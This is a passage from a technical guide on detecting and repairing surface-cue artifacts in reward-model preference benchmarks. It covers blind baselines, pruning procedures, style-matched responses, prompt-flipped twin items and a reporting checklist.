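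Subtracting scores for two separate inputs has no such guarantee. For SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues report how much information BERT can use for each label. Averaged over the three labels, this is about 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone, zero from the premise alone and 1.19 from both. Subtracting the hypothesis figure from the premise figure gives −0.57, a negative value even though adding the premise helps. With the conditional form, the premise adds 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits. So slightly more than half of the information that BERT can use depends on having the premise, even in the dataset best known for its hypothesis-only artifacts.

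The result describes the pairs and the family V, not a particular reward model. Model 1 and Model 2 could be tested on the same benchmark and use the same available information differently. A large value also doesn't rule out artifacts that involve the prompt. In the benchmark with lists and question marks, the prompt would add a full bit.

The choice of the family V can change the answer completely. A logistic regression on differences in word counts can't use the prompt, because both responses share it and its counts cancel. With that family, the prompt would add zero bits on every benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the input and the label are related. For a reward model benchmark, a sensible choice is the type of language model that developers use to build reward models, and researchers should always name the family when they report the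 result.

Small benchmarks make the estimate of usable information unreliable. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for too long, usable information fell to its lowest point while accuracy had barely declined, because the models became less certain of the correct labels long before they began to predict wrong ones. With only a few hundred pairs, the estimate can even be negative. The tester should therefore use pairs from the training folds to decide when to stop training, and repeat the estimate with several random splits.

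## Repairing the pairs and reporting the result

Designers who find high blind accuracy can publish the score, remove the pairs that cause it, rewrite the responses in matching styles, or write prompts that reverse the labels. Each option takes more work than the one before it, and all but the first change what the benchmark tests.

### Publishing the blind score

The easiest step is to print each subset's blind accuracy next to the reward models' scores. That accuracy has to be measured on the pairs that people will use. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 sets of five responses ranging in tone from very cold to very warm. The sets are for steering, a technique that changes a language model's behavior by shifting its internal activations. They tried to keep length from giving away the tone, and they published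 several baselines that predict the tone of a single response.

| Baseline | Cold, neutral or warm (%) | Five levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 40 | 20 |
| Word count | 48.3 | 23.6 |
| Seven surface features | 65.6 | 43.1 |
| Word frequencies | 74.3 | 56.1 |
| Small encoder (ModernBERT) | 72.4 | 53.4 |

High scores in the last two rows are not a problem, because warmth is supposed to show in the wording. Word count scores only 23.6%, but the steering experiments use just the warmest and coldest response of each set. The warmest is longer in 79.5% of these pairs, so the length rule scores about 80% on them. Ogasawara and colleagues report both figures and suggest requiring this kind of audit before accepting new steering datasets.

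A second useful figure is each reward model's accuracy on the pairs the baseline gets wrong, like the Hard part of the inference data. No model can get these pairs right by following the baseline's cue. If the baseline is a trained classifier, its predictions must come from held-out folds.

This second figure is biased against any model that uses the cue. Suppose the baseline gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right and a reward model gets 850 right. If the reward model doesn't use the cue and both groups of pairs are equally hard, it scores about 85% on each. If it gives the cue some weight, it might get 644 of the 700 right (92%) and 206 of the 300 (69%). The 69% makes it look poor, but that figure covers only the pairs in which the cue hurt. Even a model that uses the cue only to break ties will lose points, although that is a reasonable way to use a cue that is right 70% of the time.

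Wrong labels make the bias worse. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and the baseline picks the truly better response 70% of the time because it detects real quality. It then disagrees with the label in 285 of the 950 correctly labeled pairs and in 35 of the 50 mislabeled ones. Wrong labels make up 5% of the benchmark but 11% of the blind-failed pairs, so a perfect reward model would score only 89% on those pairs.

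A fairer report gives the accuracy on each group, the group sizes, and the unweighted average of the two accuracies. In the first example, this average is about 80%. The baseline gets (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, an appropriate score for a rule without access to the prompt. The average still assumes that the two groups are equally hard apart from the cue, which the method doesn't guarantee.

### Removing pairs with Audit-Prune

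Pruning deletes the pairs that do most to make the labels predictable. Namjoo and colleagues developed a pruning procedure called Audit-Prune and applied it to TruthfulQA with their six surface features.

The procedure gives each pair a score. For every feature, take its value in the true answer minus its value in the false one, and divide by the feature's standard deviation. This is the pair's gap on that feature. Averaging the gaps over all pairs gives the overall gap. Then fit the logistic regression from the audit, which gives each feature f a weight β. The pair's score is

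b = sum of |β_f| × |gap_f| over the features whose gap has the same sign as the overall gap

Suppose true answers generally have more negations and more words, with weights of 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for words. In one pair, the true answer has more negations (a gap of +1.5) but fewer words (−1). The word gap runs against the general pattern, so it adds 0 to the score, which is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A pair with the opposite gaps scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The first pair should be removed because it strengthens the negation cue, which is the main one, while the second pair weakens it.

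The full procedure is:

1. Choose a limit for the cross-validated AUC. Namjoo and colleagues used 0.53.
2. Fit the regression on all the pairs and score each one.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score.
4. Refit the regression, recompute the standard deviations and gaps, and score the remaining pairs again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the AUC is at or below the limit.
6. Go through the removed pairs and put back each one whose return keeps the AUC within the limit. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

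On TruthfulQA, this cut the 790 pairs to 476, including 89 that step 6 restored. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the accuracy on single answers fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Refitting was also essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs only once and removed them in order of those scores, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they removed.

The procedure takes the best single step each time and doesn't search for the largest possible subset, so a looser limit can leave fewer pairs. It kept 536 pairs with a limit of 0.56 but only 497 with a limit of 0.57.

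Pruning also changed the mix of topics. All 37 categories remain, but the subset keeps only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics, compared with 78 of 100 about general misconceptions. The loss among superstitions makes sense because negation was the strongest cue. Someone who regards those negations as legitimate would say the procedure removed good questions.

Namjoo and colleagues ran 14 openly available language models on both versions to check whether the smaller test still ranks them in the same way. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. For 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, it averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915. The pruned subset agrees with the full test slightly less than a typical random subset does, but the difference is not unusual. The models range from the tiny DistilGPT-2 to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters,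 and it is easy to preserve the ranking of models that differ so much in ability. A successful repair should also change the order if some models had gained more from the cue than others, so perfect agreement isn't the goal.

### Iterative bias pruning and random removal

Audit-Prune can remove only the cues that its features measure. Brown and colleagues proposed iterative bias pruning, which works with any cross-validated probe. The probe gives every item a bias score. Each round removes a batch of the highest-scoring items, retrains the probe on the rest and scores them again. The procedure stops when it has removed a set number of items or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Each round repeats the whole cross-validation, so removing items in large batches saves a lot of computing time.

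They measured success by the gap between a model's score with the video and its score without it. The equivalent for a reward model is its accuracy with the true prompt minus its accuracy without it. The most important part of their design is the comparison with random removal, because deleting half of a test can change the gap by chance.

The table gives results on VSI-Bench for a video model that Brown and colleagues had fine-tuned on questions from the same templates. They made the strongest version of the benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each question type rather than with the algorithm. For example, one filter removes questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category.

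| Version | Questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random removal of 54% | About 2,360 | 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | About 2,360 | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The filters lowered the score without the video from 44.7% to 32.0% and the score with it from 57.1% to 48.7%, which widened the gap between them. Removing questions at random did not change the gap, so the widening depends on which questions are removed. It also depends on the model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning. For five other models, it widened by at most 2.2 points or, in one case, shrank slightly. This is plausible because removing shortcuts should have little effect on a model that never learned them.

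On MMMU, where the probe had found few learnable patterns, pruning 100 questions increased the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random, repeated 1,000 times, gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8, so the increase could be due to chance.

The filters removed 86% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate test rather than a replacement. Such losses are an even bigger problem for reward model benchmarks. Cutting a subset of 100 pairs by 54% raises the standard error of a blind accuracy from 5 percentage points to more than 7.

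### Auditing again with a different probe

A low score from the probe that did the pruning is weak evidence of a clean test, because the procedure selected the remaining pairs to make that probe fail. If a probe gets 500 of 1,000 artifact-free pairs right by luck and the designers delete 200 of those 500, its saved predictions are right for 300 of the remaining 800 pairs, or 37.5%. The benchmark then seems harder to guess, although it never had an artifact. Retraining the probe weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The AUC of 0.528 for the pruned TruthfulQA has the same problem, since Audit-Prune used that figure to decide when to stop and which pairs to restore.

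Different probes also find different pairs. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues used their language model to select 200 questions for removal and their random forest to select 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. This may be partly because the probes ranked questions by different scores, with the language model's scores excluding what it already knew before training. But replacing one language model with another also changed about 40% of the top 1,000, even with the same type of score. A test pruned with one probe may therefore still be easy for another. Brown and colleagues didn't audit their own pruned version again, but they recommend auditing any pruned test again, with grouped folds, before releasing it.

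Namjoo and colleagues trained nine text classifiers on the 476 remaining pairs and tested them on the flipped set, where false answers imitate the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. Five of the nine did significantly better than after training on all 790 pairs, and training on random subsets of 476 pairs did not help those five. The weakest, built on Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. So pruning removed patterns that full-text classifiers had been learning. But 45.0% is still below chance, which suggests that this classifier still relied on style. Retraining the response-only language model that scored 83% on the full set would be a more demanding test, but there seems to be no published result for that.

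Namjoo and colleagues also compared their method with AFLite, an older pruning algorithm that removes the examples a classifier can most easily predict from neural representations of the text. With 476 pairs left, the surface audit gave an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune. This result is unsurprising because Audit-Prune was minimizing the measure used in the comparison. A fair comparison would use a third probe that neither method had used.

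### Matching the style of the responses

Designers can rewrite responses so that style and label are unrelated, instead of deleting the pairs in which style gives away the label. RM-Bench does this, first reducing differences in authorship by using GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs, though the harmful answers in the safety section come from an uncensored Llama model. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers. For math and code, the designers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept a correct one and an incorrect one.

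The original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the symbols that produce headers, lists and bold type. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarized that version to make a short one. These three styles give the nine pairings described earlier. *RM-Bench* reports accuracy for each pairing in a grid, shown here for the chat pairs and a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM.

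| Chosen response | Rejected: short (%) | Rejected: detailed, plain (%) | Rejected: detailed, Markdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed, plain | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Detailed, Markdown | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

The Normal cells on the diagonal average 72.1%, the Easy cells below it 93.3% and the Hard cells above it 18.6%. When the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, this reward model nearly always picks the wrong one, although it picks the correct one 84% of the time when given the short versions of both.

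A rule that picks the more elaborate style without reading the prompt solves the Easy pairs and fails the Hard ones. This split has a big advantage over one made afterward because both sets contain the same answers to the same prompts, so neither has harder questions. The Hard score alone is still biased against any model that gives style some weight, so it should appear beside the other two scores.

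The pooled average does not show most of this. The table combines three results from 2024 with two that Wang and colleagues published in 2026. One of the 2026 results is for the Gemma 2 9B model mentioned earlier, and the other is for a model trained on the same pairs, reweighted to reduce the model's reliance on style.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
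| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The first three models' average scores are within 0.6 points of one another, but their scores on Hard differ by up to 9.5 points, and the order is reversed. For the Gemma models, reweighting cut the difference between Easy and Hard from 45.2 points to 17.0 but moved the average by only half a point, so comparing averages would miss the change. Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench's own splits, so the gain on Hard may not carry over fully to other tests. The reweighted model's score on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

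Responses matched on style category can still differ in other ways. In the chat section, the detailed plain responses average 351 tokens when chosen and 406 when rejected, so some length information may remain even in the Normal split. In code, the "short" chosen responses average 503 tokens and the detailed plain ones 628. The gap is much larger in chat, where the short ones average 40. Style matching also doesn't make refusals any harder to recognize.

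The method is labor-intensive because rewriting can change the content, so someone has to check every rewritten pair again. A summary may leave out the sentence that contained the error, in which case both responses are correct and the label means nothing.

### Flipping the prompt

The most thorough repair keeps both responses and adds a second prompt for which the originally worse response is better. For example, "Canberra" is better than "Sydney" when the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is better when it asks for the capital of New South Wales. The two items then have identical responses and opposite labels.

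If a benchmark consists entirely of twins, every prompt-free rule scores exactly 50%. The proof is short. Take responses A and B, where A is the chosen one under prompt x₁ and B under prompt x₂. A prompt-free rule sees only A and B, so it treats both items in the same way. Let p be the probability that it picks A, which is 1 or 0 for a rule without randomness and ½ for a tie. It is right with probability p on the first item and 1 − p on the second. Its average accuracy on the twins is

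[p + (1 − p)]/2 = 1/2

This holds for every set of twins, and therefore for the whole benchmark. It applies to counting words, to the largest language model and to cues that nobody has thought of. A rule that guesses at random has an expected score of 50%, but a single run can differ. The proof requires that the responses be identical in both items, including their formatting, and that their order not reveal the label.

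The rule also has to be the same for both twins, which matters in cross-validation. If one twin is in the training data, a probe that memorizes it learns to prefer the response that is wrong for the other. With five random folds, this happens to about 80% of the items. A perfect memorizer gets all of those wrong and half of the rest right, so it scores about

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%

Twins must therefore be in the same fold. A blind accuracy far from 50% on such a benchmark points to an error in the folds, the order or the code rather than an artifact in the responses.

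Twins also make a reward model's score easier to interpret. Let f be the share of twins in which it gets both items right, and w the share in which it gets both wrong. In all the others it gets one of the two, so

accuracy = 50% + (f − w)/2

An accuracy of 70% means that the model correctly reversed its preference on at least 40% of the response pairs (f ≥ 40%), which it can't do without using the prompt. Designers should report f alongside accuracy, because any fixed prompt-free rule has an f of zero.

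### Writing prompts that reverse a preference

The easiest way to flip a pair is to add an instruction to the prompt that asks for a bad answer. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, did this with pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A model that followed the instruction should have preferred the originally rejected response most of the time, but only two of the nine models they tested did. The method works for any pair, but it has a serious weakness as a repair, because a model can recognize the added sentence, reverse its usual preference and get both the original and the flipped pair right without reading the rest of the prompt. The proof does not cover artifacts like this one, which involve the prompt.

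More natural flips take more work. For their RPR datasets, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two contexts for each ambiguous prompt, and a response to suit each context. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context specifies nutritional facts and history, and the other specifies the economic impact on the food industry. The contexts are either one-sentence criteria or descriptions of the user's situation. The table compares RPR with two other datasets that include a context. It shows the range of accuracies for eight existing models and the result for a reward model that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned on RPR's training data and other data.

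| Dataset | Eight models, no context (%) | Eight models, with context (%) | Fine-tuned model, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, criteria | 49.4–52.3 | 67.9–92.5 | 98.5 |
| RPR, situations | 49.4–52.3 | 63.4–81.1 | 96.2 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 49.6–57.3 | 56.4–68.7 | 78.7 |
| Preference Bench | 80.0–95.0 | 81.1–95.1 | 91.9 |

Preference Bench shows that adding a context to a pair doesn't make the context necessary. The models do almost as well without it, because the better response is nearly always better with or without the context. The RPR figures without context are close to 50%, as expected from the proof, but not exact. A fixed rule would score exactly 50% if the test counted both twins of every pair and counted each tie as half. One scored 52.3%, so probably either some twins are missing from the count or ties counted as something other than half.

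RPR's labels are clear, but this makes the task easy once the context is known. In samples of 100, people agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for situations. Pitis and colleagues accepted this to avoid ambiguous pairs. Multifaceted Bench pairs responses written for different system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot), and nobody designed the pairs to reverse a preference, so unclear labels may partly explain its lower scores with context.

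RMGAP, the benchmark in which each of four responses is the best for its own prompt, is the newest example and the most directly aimed at reward models. Zhou and Li planned the differences between responses in advance by rating style on five scales, such as formality and technicality, with five levels each, and requiring any two responses to the same request to differ by at least eight levels in total. A language model then saw all four responses together and wrote a prompt for each. Two other models reviewed the results, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the items themselves. They started with 3,371 seed prompts and finished with 1,097 items.

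By the formula for twins, the best model's 70.0% on RMGAP means that it correctly reversed its preference for at least about 40% of response pairs. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. The same model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time, so some of its preference changes are reactions to phrasing and not to the request. A reward model could also choose correctly by matching words, because the model that wrote the prompts had seen the responses and may have borrowed their words. Testers should therefore also run a baseline that picks the response sharing the most words with the prompt.

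These are the main preference datasets with reversed labels that a search turns up, and all of them concern style, emphasis or user needs. Labels based on correctness or safety are much harder to reverse, because no sensible prompt makes a wrong calculation right, or instructions for a weapon better than a refusal. Long responses also tend to name their subject, which limits the prompts that could fit both responses. Twins remove quality differences visible in the responses alone, along with the artifacts, so a benchmark made only of twins couldn't show whether a reward model prefers true statements to false ones. They work best as a separate section of a benchmark.

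Adding twins to some existing benchmarks could take little work. In the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, the rejected responses answer rewritten versions of the prompt. If Malik and colleagues kept the rewritten prompts, each could become a new item with the same two responses and the labels swapped. The length and list patterns that predict rejection in Focus would then cancel exactly. Somebody would still have to check that each rejected response is a good answer to its rewritten prompt. LLMBar Neighbor in the original RewardBench has a similar structure and could be extended the same way.

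### A checklist for the documentation

A benchmark's documentation should include:

- **Authorship:** the model or person that wrote each response, the instructions they followed and the filters applied afterward. RewardBench 2 lists the 20 models behind its responses, and a record for each pair is better still.
- **Blind accuracy by subset:** the length rule, a surface-feature baseline and a response-only classifier, with the number of pairs and the standard error.
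- **Method:** the classifier's base model, the rule for grouping related pairs into folds, and its result on a planted artifact.
- **Reward models without the prompt:** accuracy with an empty prompt and with swapped prompts, reported separately.
- **Both halves:** each reward model's accuracy on the blind-solved and the blind-failed pairs, and the equal-weight average.
- **Pruning:** the probe and threshold, the number of pairs removed from each subset, a comparison with random removal, an audit by a different probe, and the removed pairs themselves.
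- **Flipped prompts:** which items are twins, and how often each reward model gets both right.
- **Cues left in place:** any known cue that the designers consider legitimate, such as refusals in safety pairs, and their reasons.
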